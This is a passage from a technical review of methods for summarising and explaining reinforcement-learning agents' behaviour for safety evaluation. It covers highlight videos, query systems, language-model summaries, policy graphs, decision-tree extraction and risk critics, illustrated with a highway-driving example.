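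Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the correct trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users, but three of them later rejected it for a vaguer answer. They complained that the clips tended to show the agent close to a crash without showing what had triggered it. One said that even 100 videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute". To test whether lane 2 matters, a person needs to see the agent above another car in lane 3, and HIGHLIGHTS doesn't let users request that clip.

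Thirteen participants are too few to establish that one system is better, and the paper's first author interviewed all of them. The task was also easier than an evaluator's. Participants knew that a fault existed and what it looked like, and the fault was triggered by a combination of two ASQ-IT menu items. If the agent had failed only when closing on another car at more than 10 metres per second, no query on those menus would have isolated the cause.

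Evaluators also need to interpret query results carefully. If no clip matches, the behaviour is missing from the library, but the agent might still be capable of it. When many clips matched, the study's version of the system showed up to four at random, with an option to load more. Suppose 400 recorded clips show the highway agent moving left with a car nearby, and two of them end in a collision. Four random clips have only about a 2% chance of including a collision. Asking for collisions directly is much better, if the menus include them. Amitai and colleagues' version for the video game Frogger, for instance, let users ask for clips that ended with the frog drowning. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression and then asking questions with the query system.

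### Descriptions written by a language model

Both systems leave viewers to work out the pattern themselves. Admoni and colleagues' SySLLM uses a language model to find it. A captioning program first turns each observation and action into words, such as a description of a locked door with a key to its left, followed by "move forward". The language model then receives the captions for many episodes, with a description of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's policy.

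The method was tested on nine agents. Seven acted in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as unlocking doors or avoiding lava. The other two played Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is far behind current models. It received 50 episodes for each MiniGrid agent and five for each Crafter agent. The Crafter records were too long to process at once, so the model summarised each episode separately and then summarised the summaries.

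Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers generated ten summaries of each MiniGrid agent and kept one. They converted each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, averaged the ten vectors, and ranked the summaries by distance from the average. The closest summaries tended to be too general and the furthest too specific, so the researchers chose one from the middle of the ranking. This is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but if only one of the ten summaries mentioned a dangerous habit, that summary would probably be discarded.

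To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. For each of eight agents, three students watched a video of about two minutes and wrote their own summary. The researchers broke all the summaries into separate points and compared them, counting a partial match as half. The final 2026 version of *From Actions to Words* reports two averages:

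- Recall, the share of the experts' points that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, was 0.840. It ranged from 0.687 to 0.931 across the eight agents.
- Precision, the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted, was 0.839, with a range of 0.769 to 0.929.

To measure precision, which checks for invented content, the experts judged whether each point they had not made themselves was right. All three rejected the claim that an agent crossing a walled grid often checked for walls in its path and in adjacent tiles. Admoni and colleagues describe such inventions as rare, but the summaries still lost about 16% of the available marks for precision, and a reader without the videos would not know which points to doubt.

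These scores also don't measure how well the summaries cover failures. If a failure occurs in neither the 50 recorded episodes nor the two-minute video, a summary that leaves it out can still get full marks. A video also can't verify every claim in a summary. According to one summary, an agent consistently avoided lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". Viewers can confirm that the agent avoided the lava, but the claim of awareness is the language model's interpretation.

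The one summary that the researchers published in full, in the 2025 version, contains several errors. It describes an agent that finds a key and unlocks a door. It gives the number of episodes as 70, which was the maximum number of steps in an episode; the language model had received 50 episodes. It concludes that the agent had a limited range of vision and recommends extending it, although this agent could see every cell in front of it. It also reports no evidence that the agent ever got stuck. In a separate test of 500 episodes, the agent succeeded only 93% of the time. At that rate, 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average, and the chance of having none is under 3%, so the language model's input probably included failures that the summary omits.

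Admoni and colleagues also checked claims against performance figures. For example, they matched the claim that this agent turns towards the nearest key or door to the agent's success rate of 0.93 and its short episodes. This is a weak test, because an agent could do equally well by following a different rule. To check the claim properly, testers would have to count how often the agent turned towards the nearest object when it had a choice.

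More encouragingly, when a MiniGrid agent chose every action at random, the language model described it as unstructured and repetitive and did not invent a strategy for it. An untrained network could be a harder test, because it may behave quite regularly, for example by turning left in almost every state, and a language model could easily describe that as a deliberate strategy.

In the user study, 192 people compared SySLLM's text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos after watching two minutes of ordinary behaviour. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions about quality, and 75.5% of participants preferred it. They then had to use a summary to pick out the right agent from three short videos. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary for any of the three agents. For one of them, an agent that could see only a short distance, people who read the text were significantly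 more confident but not significantly more accurate, which is a disadvantage in a safety evaluation.

Some participants liked the text because it told them why the agent acted. One had seen the agent make apparently random turns and wrote, "The summary explains why." But the language model had only a written record of what the agent saw and did, and no access to the agent's network, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* that correctness remains a general difficulty for written explanations. They convert the text into explicit rules, which are easier to test.

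### Scores for a named behaviour

"The agent often brakes late" is hard to check until somebody defines "often" and "late". Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies, and a higher $m(\pi)$ means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. In practice, the evaluator collects a fixed set of observations, gives each one to the network, and averages some function of the action probabilities that come out. For tailgating, Rachum and colleagues use observations $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ in which the agent's car is near the one ahead, and average the probability that it does not slow down:

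$$m_{\text{tail}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\left[\,1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\,\right]$$

A measure of late braking can build on this. The invented highway agent cannot brake, so the example uses an agent like Rachum and colleagues', which can. Let $\mathcal{D}_3$ be a set of observations in which the car will hit a slower one in three seconds unless it brakes, and $\mathcal{D}_1$ a similar set with one second left. In both sets, the neighbouring lanes are blocked. An agent that brakes late will slow down in $\mathcal{D}_1$ but not in $\mathcal{D}_3$:

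$$m_{\text{late}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_1}\left[\pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_3}\left[\pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\right]$$

Three made-up agents show how this works and how it can mislead. The last column is the tailgating measure calculated on $\mathcal{D}_3$.

| Agent | Average probability of "slower", 3 seconds left | Average probability of "slower", 1 second left | $m_{\text{late}}$ | Probability of not slowing, 3 seconds left |
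|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes in time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brakes late | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hardly ever brakes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

The agent that hardly ever brakes scores as well on $m_{\text{late}}$ as the one that brakes in time. The last column separates the safe agent from the other two but barely distinguishes late braking from no braking. An evaluator needs both numbers and should also look at individual observations, because both numbers are averages and could hide the fact that an agent never brakes for lorries.

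Because the observations are fixed, an evaluator can apply the same measure to the small network, the large network and every checkpoint. The measure doesn't require simulated driving, so chance events in traffic don't affect the score. The score also changes smoothly with the network's weights, so researchers can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it.

Choosing the observations is the difficult part. Rachum and colleagues built their own example, a measure of moves that lead to collisions, from six hand-picked observations, each taken from a recorded drive two steps before it ended in a crash. They warn that such choices can easily go wrong. One agent might begin to overtake 20 metres behind the car ahead and another at 10 metres, so a measure built around 20 metres would miss the second agent's overtaking. An agent might also behave absurdly in situations that it never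 gets into. A cautious agent that always keeps its distance could score badly on $\mathcal{D}_3$ without ever being three seconds from a collision. Many behaviours, including overtaking, also take several different actions in sequence, which a simple average doesn't capture.

A behaviour measure can show that an agent brakes late, but not why. Rachum and colleagues' paper defines the problem of explaining behaviours but does not implement a solution. They discuss how researchers could adapt three existing methods, though these adaptations still need to be built and tested. One would identify the training experiences that raised or lowered the agent's score on a behaviour measure. Another would divide the score among the input features, so that an evaluator could see how much depends on, for example, the distance to the car ahead. Calculating this exactly is practical only for about 20 features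 or fewer, and even the small highway observation has 25. The third would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings the score down to a chosen level.

### What happens to a rare failure

Suppose the highway agent has a fault that causes a crash once in 100,000 episodes. The crash happens when the agent moves left to overtake just as a much faster car comes up from behind in the left lane. The agent observes only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so the 25 numbers in its observation don't include the fast car.

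Most summaries would miss this because the crash would not be in the recordings. In Admoni and colleagues' user study, HIGHLIGHTS chose 20 clips from 300 episodes, and SySLLM worked from 50 episodes. A sample of 300 episodes would have a 0.3% chance of containing the crash, and a sample of 50 would have a 0.05% chance. An ASQ-IT library of 10,000 episodes would have about a 10% chance. Testers can improve the odds by deliberately searching for failures, as Uesato and colleagues did with their failure predictor, and adding them to the recordings. Even if the recordings contain a crash, the summary may leave it out.

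| Form of summary | Would it show the recorded crash? | What else it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | Probably not. The agent cannot see the fast car, so its Q-values give no sign of danger | Ordinary driving, and how often the situations shown occur |
| ASQ-IT | Yes, if the menus include collisions and the reader asks for them | Anything nobody asks about, and anything the menus cannot express |
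| SySLLM | Only if the captions mention the crash and the language model considers it worth reporting | One-off events, and reliable counts |
| Behaviour measure | No. The observation is the same with or without the fast car, so the score is too | Behaviours nobody thought to define, and what happens after the action |

SySLLM is probably the easiest to improve. Its prompt focused mainly on recurring patterns, and an evaluator could also request every collision and near miss. It would be safer still to have an ordinary program, rather than the language model, count the collisions in the records and list the episodes where they occur. The evaluator can then watch all of these episodes or have the language model describe each one separately. The program can also count how often each situation occurs, which readers cannot reliably learn from any of the four forms.

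Evaluators can also create situations instead of waiting for them. Saulières describes a method by Rupprecht and colleagues, tested on Atari video games, that uses a generative model to produce states meeting a chosen condition, such as a high Q-value for a particular action. People then judge whether the action makes sense in those states. For the highway agent, an evaluator could generate states in which the agent rates moving left highly and look for any with a parked car in the left lane. That would expose the misplaced confidence that HIGHLIGHTS misses, although someone would have to discard states that could never occur on a road. It still wouldn't reveal the car approaching from behind, because none of the agent's 25 inputs can represent it. To find that fault, testers have to vary the simulated traffic, including the vehicles that the agent cannot observe.

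## Summarising behaviour with graphs, trees and rules

A graph of the agent's behaviour can show how often each situation in the recordings occurs and what usually follows it, which clips, written summaries and behaviour measures don't show reliably. Decision trees and logical rules also describe when the agent takes each action, precisely enough for a computer to check. To stay short, graphs, trees and rules all have to treat many different states as the same, which can hide a dangerous state.

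### How a policy graph is built

In a policy graph, each node stands for a group of similar states, and each arrow stands for a move from one group to another. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposed such graphs to explain a whole policy instead of single decisions. To build one, researchers record the agent in a simulator, assign each recorded state to a group, and count how often the agent took each action in each group and which group it reached next. They use these counts to estimate $P(a \mid c)$, the chance that the agent takes action $a$ in group $c$, and $P(c' \mid c, a)$, the chance that this action leads to group $c'$.

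The difficult step is choosing how to group states. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes states with yes-or-no predicates, and two states share a node if they satisfy exactly the same ones. Ten predicates allow up to 1,024 nodes, although many combinations may never occur. Topin and Veloso start with a single node containing every state and keep splitting it by the features that matter most.

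For the highway agent, two predicates are enough for a small graph: whether there is a slow car ahead, and whether the left lane is free. If the second only matters when there is a slow car ahead, the graph has three nodes. Suppose 400 recorded steps give these counts:

| Node | Steps | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 250 | Kept lane or moved right, road still clear: 210. Kept lane and reached a slow car, left lane free: 20. Kept lane and reached a slow car, left lane occupied: 20 |
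| Room to pass (slow car ahead, left lane free) | 50 | Moved left, road clear: 40. Kept lane, still room to pass: 5. Kept lane until the left lane filled: 5 |
| Boxed in (slow car ahead, left lane occupied) | 100 | Kept lane, still boxed in: 75. Kept lane until the left lane opened: 25 |

Dividing each count by the number of steps in its node gives the graph:

```
                    CLEAR ROAD  (stays 0.84)
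                   /  ^                  \
       keep 0.08  /   | left 0.80         \  keep 0.08
                 v    |                    v
         ROOM TO PASS    -- keep 0.10 -->    BOXED IN
         (stays 0.10)    <-- keep 0.25 --    (stays 0.75)
```

A reader can see at once from the graph that the agent usually overtakes when it has room and waits when it doesn't, but the numbers are easier to misread. The agent never moved right in the 50 "room to pass" steps, but with so few steps it could still do so about 6% of the time. Multiplying along the arrows gives a boxed-in agent a 24% chance ($0.75^5$) of still being boxed in five steps later. This is correct only if its chance of escape doesn't depend on how long it has already waited, and in a traffic jam it probably does.

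### Letting an algorithm choose the groups

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) forms the groups with a clustering algorithm and uses predicates only to label them, so a badly chosen predicate can spoil a label but can't change the graph.

CAPS needs fewer than 500 recorded steps. For each step, it stores the state, the action, the next state, the agent's estimate of its future reward, and the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, and is zero if the agent always takes the same action in that state. The clustering uses the action and the reward estimate as well as the state, because an agent may treat similar states differently.

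The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly over the space of possible states and trains a decision tree to tell them apart from the recorded ones. The regions in which recorded states dominate become the groups. Cutting the tree near its root gives a few broad groups, and cutting it lower gives many narrow ones. CAPS picks the height $l$ with the lowest total penalty:

$$l^* = \arg\min_{l}\left[\zeta(C_l) + \frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c \in C_l} H(\Pi(c)) + \alpha\,|C_l|\right]$$

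Here $C_l$ is the set of groups at height $l$. The first term, $\zeta$, compares each node's average value with the discounted value of the nodes that follow it. A large difference suggests that the arrows misrepresent what happens next, although part of the difference is reward earned on the way, which the published formula leaves out. The second term is the average entropy of the actions within each node, which is high when the agent takes different actions in the same node. The third adds a penalty of $\alpha$ for each node, to keep the graph readable.

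In the highway graph, merging "room to pass" with "boxed in" gives one node, "slow car ahead", in which the agent moved left 40 times and kept its lane 110 times. The average entropy rises from about 0.32 bits to 0.54, and the graph loses one node. If the first term barely changed, CAPS would select the merged graph for any $\alpha$ above about 0.22. The merged graph doesn't show that the agent checks the left lane, so whether readers learn this depends on $\alpha$.

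To label a node, CAPS keeps every predicate that is true in more than a set share of the node's states. It joins two predicates with "and" if they tend to be true together, and otherwise with "or". An earlier method by Hayes and Shah kept only predicates that were true in every state, and often produced no label. CAPS is less strict, but some of its labels carry little information, such as one for the CartPole task that begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right".

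CAPS also marks as critical the 10% of nodes in which the agent is most decisive. This criterion identifies confidence rather than danger, and because the cut-off is relative, every graph has critical nodes, even if the agent has learned nothing.

McCalmon and colleagues tested the graphs with online workers on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. Each worker saw one still picture, and had to find the matching node and predict the agent's next action. Without a graph, only 3% predicted the action, far below the one in three expected from guessing, presumably because the obvious move is to accelerate towards the goal. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both answers right, compared with 16% for the better of two earlier kinds of graph. The paper's headline figures, 80% and 10%, cover only the 20 people in each group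 who took longest. The earlier graphs also had no English labels, so the study can't separate the effect of better grouping from that of adding words.

Mountain Car's state has two numbers, and the largest state in the 2022 experiments, Lunar Lander's, has eight. The highway agent's state has 25. Fewer than 500 points are very sparse in 25 dimensions, and it is unclear whether CLTree would still find sensible groups.

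### How a node can hide a dangerous state

Grouping fails most obviously when an agent acts differently in states that share a node. In the merged "slow car ahead" node, the agent moves left 27% of the time. A careful agent that moves left only when the left lane is free could produce that figure, but so could a reckless one that moves left in 13 of the 50 states with a free lane and 27 of the 100 with an occupied one. Unless the recording includes a crash, the reader can't tell the two agents apart.

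*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) includes a milder case in a graph for blackjack. Two of its nodes cover hands below 19 against a strong dealer, and in those nodes the agent usually stays but sometimes takes another card. The agent may be choosing at random when it holds the same hand, or it may be following a strict rule that the grouping hides, such as taking a card on 14 and staying on 18.

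When the agent's actions within a node are mixed, an evaluator can check whether the grouping or the agent's own indecision is responsible, because CAPS already records how undecided the agent is in each state. If the agent is nearly certain in every state but the node as a whole is mixed, the node combines states that the agent treats differently, and the evaluator should split it. If the agent is just as undecided in each state as in the whole node, splitting won't help.

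This check doesn't catch the more dangerous failure, in which two states need different actions but the agent takes the same one in both. Suppose the agent made one of the 40 left moves in the "room to pass" node with a car alongside, and the other driver braked in time. The left lane was free in 49 of the node's 50 states, so the label is still "slow car ahead and left lane free". The agent did what it usually does there, so the entropy term doesn't rise. If the agent failed to recognise the danger, its value estimate is as high as in the neighbouring states, and $\zeta$ doesn't rise much either. The node is good by every measure that CAPS uses, and a reader would take it as evidence that the agent checks the lane before moving.

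A grouping method based only on the agent's own actions and values can't find a dangerous state that the agent doesn't distinguish from safe ones, so the evaluator has to supply outside information about which states are dangerous. Shefin and colleagues later added separate risk estimates to CAPS nodes, though they average them over each node. A simpler precaution is to show the number of exceptions with each label ("left lane free in 49 of 50 states") and let the reader inspect them.

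### Extracting a decision tree from a network

A graph shows where the agent goes but gives only a rough idea of what it will do in a particular state. A decision tree gives an exact answer through a series of questions, such as "is the gap ahead below 20 metres?", with each path ending in a leaf that specifies an action. Saulières counts 34 works that build a readable surrogate for an agent, half of which use decision trees.

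The simplest way to build the tree is to record the network driving and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these lead it into states that the network never visited, for which it has no examples. An older imitation method, DAgger, avoids this by letting the tree drive while the network labels each state with the action it would have taken. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added a weighting for how much each state matters. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

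1. Let the network drive for several episodes, and record each state with the network's action.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, choosing each record with probability proportional to its weight $w(s)$.
3. Fit a decision tree to this training set.
4. Let the new tree drive, record the network's preferred action in every state the tree reaches, add these records to the rest, and return to step 2.
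5. After a fixed number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight is the difference between the return that the network expects in a state and the return it expects after the worst possible action there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

When the network takes its own best action, this weight equals the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS. The highway agent's score was 18 with a car alongside and 0.5 on the empty road, so the tree trains on the state with the car 36 times as often. Bastani and colleagues constructed a small problem as an extreme example of why this weighting matters. One policy agrees with the expert in all but one step and earns no reward, while another disagrees in nearly every step and earns almost the maximum reward.

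Like HIGHLIGHTS, the weight can also miss dangers that the agent doesn't recognise. If the highway agent doesn't recognise a parked car as dangerous, the weight there will be low, and training will do little to make the tree copy the network. The tree might then act safely where the network would crash, so an evaluator who relied on the tree would miss the failure.

VIPER's weighting makes trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with the state reduced to seven numbers, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a version of CartPole, a tree with one question and two leaves was enough.

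Trees are easier to verify than networks because each leaf assigns one action to every state that satisfies a short list of inequalities. If the physics is also linear within each region, a standard solver can follow all possible states from one step to the next and look for a path that ends in failure. A typical network is also made up of linear pieces, but each hidden unit can be on or off, so 100 units allow up to $2^{100}$ combinations. Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs in Pong could change before the chosen action changed. The tree took under three seconds per state. For a network, the leading verification tool of the time took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

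They also tried to prove that a 31-node tree could never lose a simplified version of Pong. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and misses it. They added one question at the top of the tree to correct the bad action, ran the solver again, and obtained the proof in under five seconds. A network would have needed retraining, which might not have removed the fault and could have introduced new ones.

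However, this fault came from the extraction and wasn't in the original network. Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't rule out other faults in the network. A safety proof for a tree therefore applies only to the tree, as does any fault found in it.

A tree can also become large even when the rule it represents is simple. Suppose the highway agent moves left when the gap ahead is less than three times the closing speed. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many questions to approximate this sloping boundary. Fewer are needed if the tree can ask about weighted sums of inputs, or if it is given a more useful input, such as the time to collision. Saulières describes surrogates of both kinds.

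### Rules learned from recorded behaviour

Inductive logic programming produces separate if-then rules instead of one large tree. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues apply it to trained agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*. A person first writes predicates for the task, such as "vehicle 3 is closer than 20 metres". Each recorded step becomes an example that lists the facts that were true, the action the agent took and the actions it didn't take. A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples.

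One test used a driving task in which a car crosses an intersection and can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. According to the learned rules, the agent sped up only when no other vehicle was in the way. The rules rarely used the predicates for a vehicle directly in front or in the same lane. This is worth investigating in an evaluation because the agent may ignore the car in front, or such cars may simply have rarely mattered in the recordings.

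The main experiments included a simulated warehouse, where two agents fetch requested shelves. Under one rule, an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Such rules are short but can still be misread. The researchers write that under another rule, an agent loads a shelf when the agent is one cell below the shelf, but the printed conditions require a distance of zero, which would put the agent directly under the shelf.

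The researchers use an activation rate to measure how well the rules match the agent. It is how often the rules called for a given action when the agent took it. In the warehouse, the rate for the whole rule set rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even the final rules did not account for about 70% of what the agents did. The rate can also overstate the match, because it leaves out cases where the rules call for an action but the agent does something else. For example, the single rule "always move forward" would score 100% for moving forward.

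The rates for individual actions are more informative. The rate for loading a shelf rose strongly during training, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues suggest that agents can replace one movement with another (three left turns make a right turn), but nothing can replace loading. At the intersection, holding speed was the hardest action to capture because the agent did so in many circumstances. If the highway agent behaves similarly, rules for changing lanes would be more reliable than rules for staying in lane, which would help evaluators when lane changes are the main danger.

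The researchers then tested the rules from the original warehouse against recordings of agents in a larger warehouse and in versions where only one shelf was requested at a time. The rules matched most actions less well, especially in the larger warehouse, but still matched loading fairly well. The experiment shows which descriptions of the agent carry over to new conditions, but not whether a robot following the rules would do the job.

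The agents' rule sets kept changing during training, even after the average reward had levelled off. Some of this change may come from the rule search, which can produce differently worded rules for much the same behaviour. But the researchers also compared the actions the rules prescribed, and these kept changing too. Two checkpoints with the same reward can therefore need different explanations. Veronese and colleagues leave safety-critical applications to future work.

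### Explaining the network or replacing it

If a tree drives well enough, the developer could use it in the car instead of the network. *SPOT* (2025) argues for this approach. Explanations of a finished network can be incomplete or misleading, whereas a person can follow a small tree by hand from the first question to the action. Any proof about the tree then applies directly to the policy driving the car, and engineers can repair a fault by editing a branch, as with the simplified Pong game.

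The price is either lower performance or a very large tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. Five of their results, as average reward with its spread, show the range:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Lunar Lander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
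| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |

On the simpler tasks, the trees performed about as well as the networks, and on Lunar Lander the tree outperformed a rather poor network. On the two tasks involving legged robots, the trees lost about half of the reward, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit on the number of leaves. The older VIPER experiments support this explanation, as a tree of 9,757 nodes kept 96% of the network's reward on HalfCheetah, although that network was much weaker. The highway agent only chooses among three actions, so its tree might lose less reward than one that sets the force at every joint.

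Average reward can understate a loss of safety. The CartPole tree earned only 2% less than the network, but the network scored the maximum of 500, so it kept the pole up in every test episode, while the tree sometimes dropped it. None of these comparisons measured harm separately from reward. A slower tree might also be safer, but an evaluator would need to test this.

One objection to deploying the trees is that people often can't read them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues argue in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people can't work through VIPER's deeper trees by hand, even though a computer can always list the rules behind a decision. A tree with hundreds of leaves may still be worth deploying because a solver can verify it, but it shouldn't count as an explanation for people.

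Ringer and Tokic prune a tree by removing its least-visited parts, running the smaller tree, and undoing the change if the reward falls too far. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, they cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average reward fell only from 237 to 206. Some of the trees in between, with about 120 leaves, did considerably worse. They also found that some rarely visited nodes were crucial for reward, so visit counts alone are a poor guide to which nodes to remove.

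This procedure needs a further check for safety. A branch that prevents one crash in 100,000 episodes would probably go unused in every test run, so pruning it would have no measured effect on reward. The tree would be shorter and easier to read but would lose the behaviour that the evaluator cares about. Developers could protect such branches by adding known dangerous states to the test runs and rejecting any change that raises the collision cost.

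Another reply is that copying a network is the wrong way to get a good tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the copied tree performs poorly when no tree can approximate the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. Both favour searching for a good tree directly. This is hard, as *SPOT* acknowledges, because changing a question near the top of the tree alters which states the agent visits later, so developers can't simply fit the tree to a fixed set of examples.

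Trees also need inputs that people can interpret. Bastani and colleagues could use a tree for Pong because they had already replaced the screen image with positions and speeds. A car with cameras would need a separate network to produce such numbers, and the tree would not explain that network. The highway agent already receives positions and speeds, so its network is a good candidate for replacement with a tree. Its developer should at least try one and report how much it reduces reward and safety. If the loss is acceptable, testers have to repeat all the tests on the tree. If the developer keeps the network, testers can still use the tree to look for possible faults, but they have to reproduce each one on the network before reporting it.

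## Showing where and why an agent may break a safety limit

The highway agent's policy graph shows that the agent usually overtakes when it has room, but not how often overtaking ends in a collision. CAPS, the clustering method for building such graphs, uses estimates of future reward but not of future harm. The action with the highest expected reward can differ from the one with the least expected harm. For example, behind the slow lorry, moving left had the higher reward Q-value but also fifteen times the expected collision cost.

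A safety evaluator also needs to know where violations are likely, which action leads to them, and whether a safe action was available. If the agent had a safe action but took an unsafe one, the developer has to correct the agent's behavior in that state. If it had no safe action, either it made a mistake earlier or the situation was dangerous for any agent.

Measuring harm directly is useful, but an agent can get a good result by following a bad rule. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) examines a network that chooses doses for patients with sepsis, in a model built from about 17,000 patient records. A model checker, which calculates exact probabilities from a mathematical model, gave a survival rate of 87.51% under this policy. That is the highest rate any policy could achieve in that model, and the lowest is 63.3%. Gross then scrambled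 the network's inputs one at a time. In 93.4% of states, the input that mattered most was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours.

Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That would make it unreliable for patients unlike those in the model. The network may also be using the last dose just to tell the model's 716 patient groups apart, which would be a different problem.

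### A separate estimate of risk

Shefin and colleagues built xSRL to add harm to the CAPS graph. They run the finished agent, record the cost of each step, and train a second network, called a risk critic, to predict the cost still to come:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\, c(s_{t'},a_{t'}) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

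For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards $c_t + \gamma_{\text{risk}}\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$. (The training formula printed in the paper leaves out the cost and the discount, presumably by mistake, since a critic that always predicted zero would satisfy it perfectly.) A second critic is trained the same way on reward, unless the agent already has a reward critic. The method doesn't need the agent's weights, and it works even if the agent trained without a safety cost.

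In xSRL's tasks, an episode ends at the first violation. If a violation costs 1 and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, then $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability of a violation. With a smaller $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$, the critic would understate the risk of a lane change that leads to a crash 50 steps later. The critic also learns only from the recordings. If they contain no crash into a parked car, it will probably miss that danger just as the agent does.

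The formula assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the action, so $Q_{\text{risk}}$ can show where this agent is likely to fail, but not whether it could have avoided the failure. Suppose the highway agent is approaching a car parked in the left lane and will eventually steer into it. $Q_{\text{risk}}$ might be 0.9 for all three actions, although a better driver could avoid the crash by staying in the current lane.

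To put these estimates on the graph, xSRL averages them over the $n$ recorded states in each node $B$:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(B,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in B} Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$$

As with the 500 merges, the average can hide a single very dangerous state.

Some agents consist of two policies, one that pursues the task and one that takes over when the risk is high. For these agents, xSRL also labels each arrow a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy chose the action in most of the node's states. A "task decision" arrow can therefore include some states where the safety policy intervened. The highway agent has a single policy, so its arrows would have neither label.

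### How well xSRL matched its agents and helped readers

Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL mainly on a navigation task, where an agent steers to a goal without hitting obstacles. They ran a basic agent with and without an attacker that forces it to take harmful actions. They also ran three safer agents, of which AdvExRL and RRL-MF use a separate safety policy and SQRL learns the task and safety together. Each result comes from about 2,000 steps and is an average over five graphs.

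| Agent | Actions that the graph predicted correctly | Error in risk | Error in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 63.4% | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| Basic agent under attack | 42.8% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| AdvExRL | 34.3% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| RRL-MF | 31.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| SQRL | 32.4% | 62.8% | 25.6% |

The paper's introduction reports a risk error below 33.5%, even under attack. Only AdvExRL has an error that low, and the other errors range from 43.1% to 62.8%. For four of the five agents, the graph also predicted the wrong action more often than the right one. An evaluator shouldn't rely on a graph this inaccurate without checking the individual states.

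The critic could be wrong about collisions even if the risk error is low, because that error appears to measure how closely the graph's averages match the critic's own estimates for single states. To check the critic, testers would have to run the agent many times from the same states and count the violations.

The user study had 270 participants in nine groups of 30, one for each combination of three explanations and three safer agents. The explanations were a local one that gave only the risk and reward estimates at particular moments, a plain CAPS graph, and the full xSRL graph. Participants watched the agent succeed undisturbed, fail under attack, and succeed under attack with a safety mechanism. They then predicted its action in a high-risk state, explained the action, and said whether the agent would reach the goal safely. They also picked the safer of two agents.

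| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Picked the safer agent (average of three groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local estimates | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Both graphs did better than the local estimates, which supports using policy summaries in safety evaluation. Adding risk estimates to the graph made little difference. xSRL and CAPS tied on the unprotected agents, which matter most to an evaluator, and the 3.7-point gap on the protected ones is about ten answers out of 270. The gap may be larger, because the paper's separate results for each protected agent imply an average of about 65% for CAPS, not 73.7%. Every group saw the videos with some explanation, so the study doesn't measure how much people would have understood from the videos alone.

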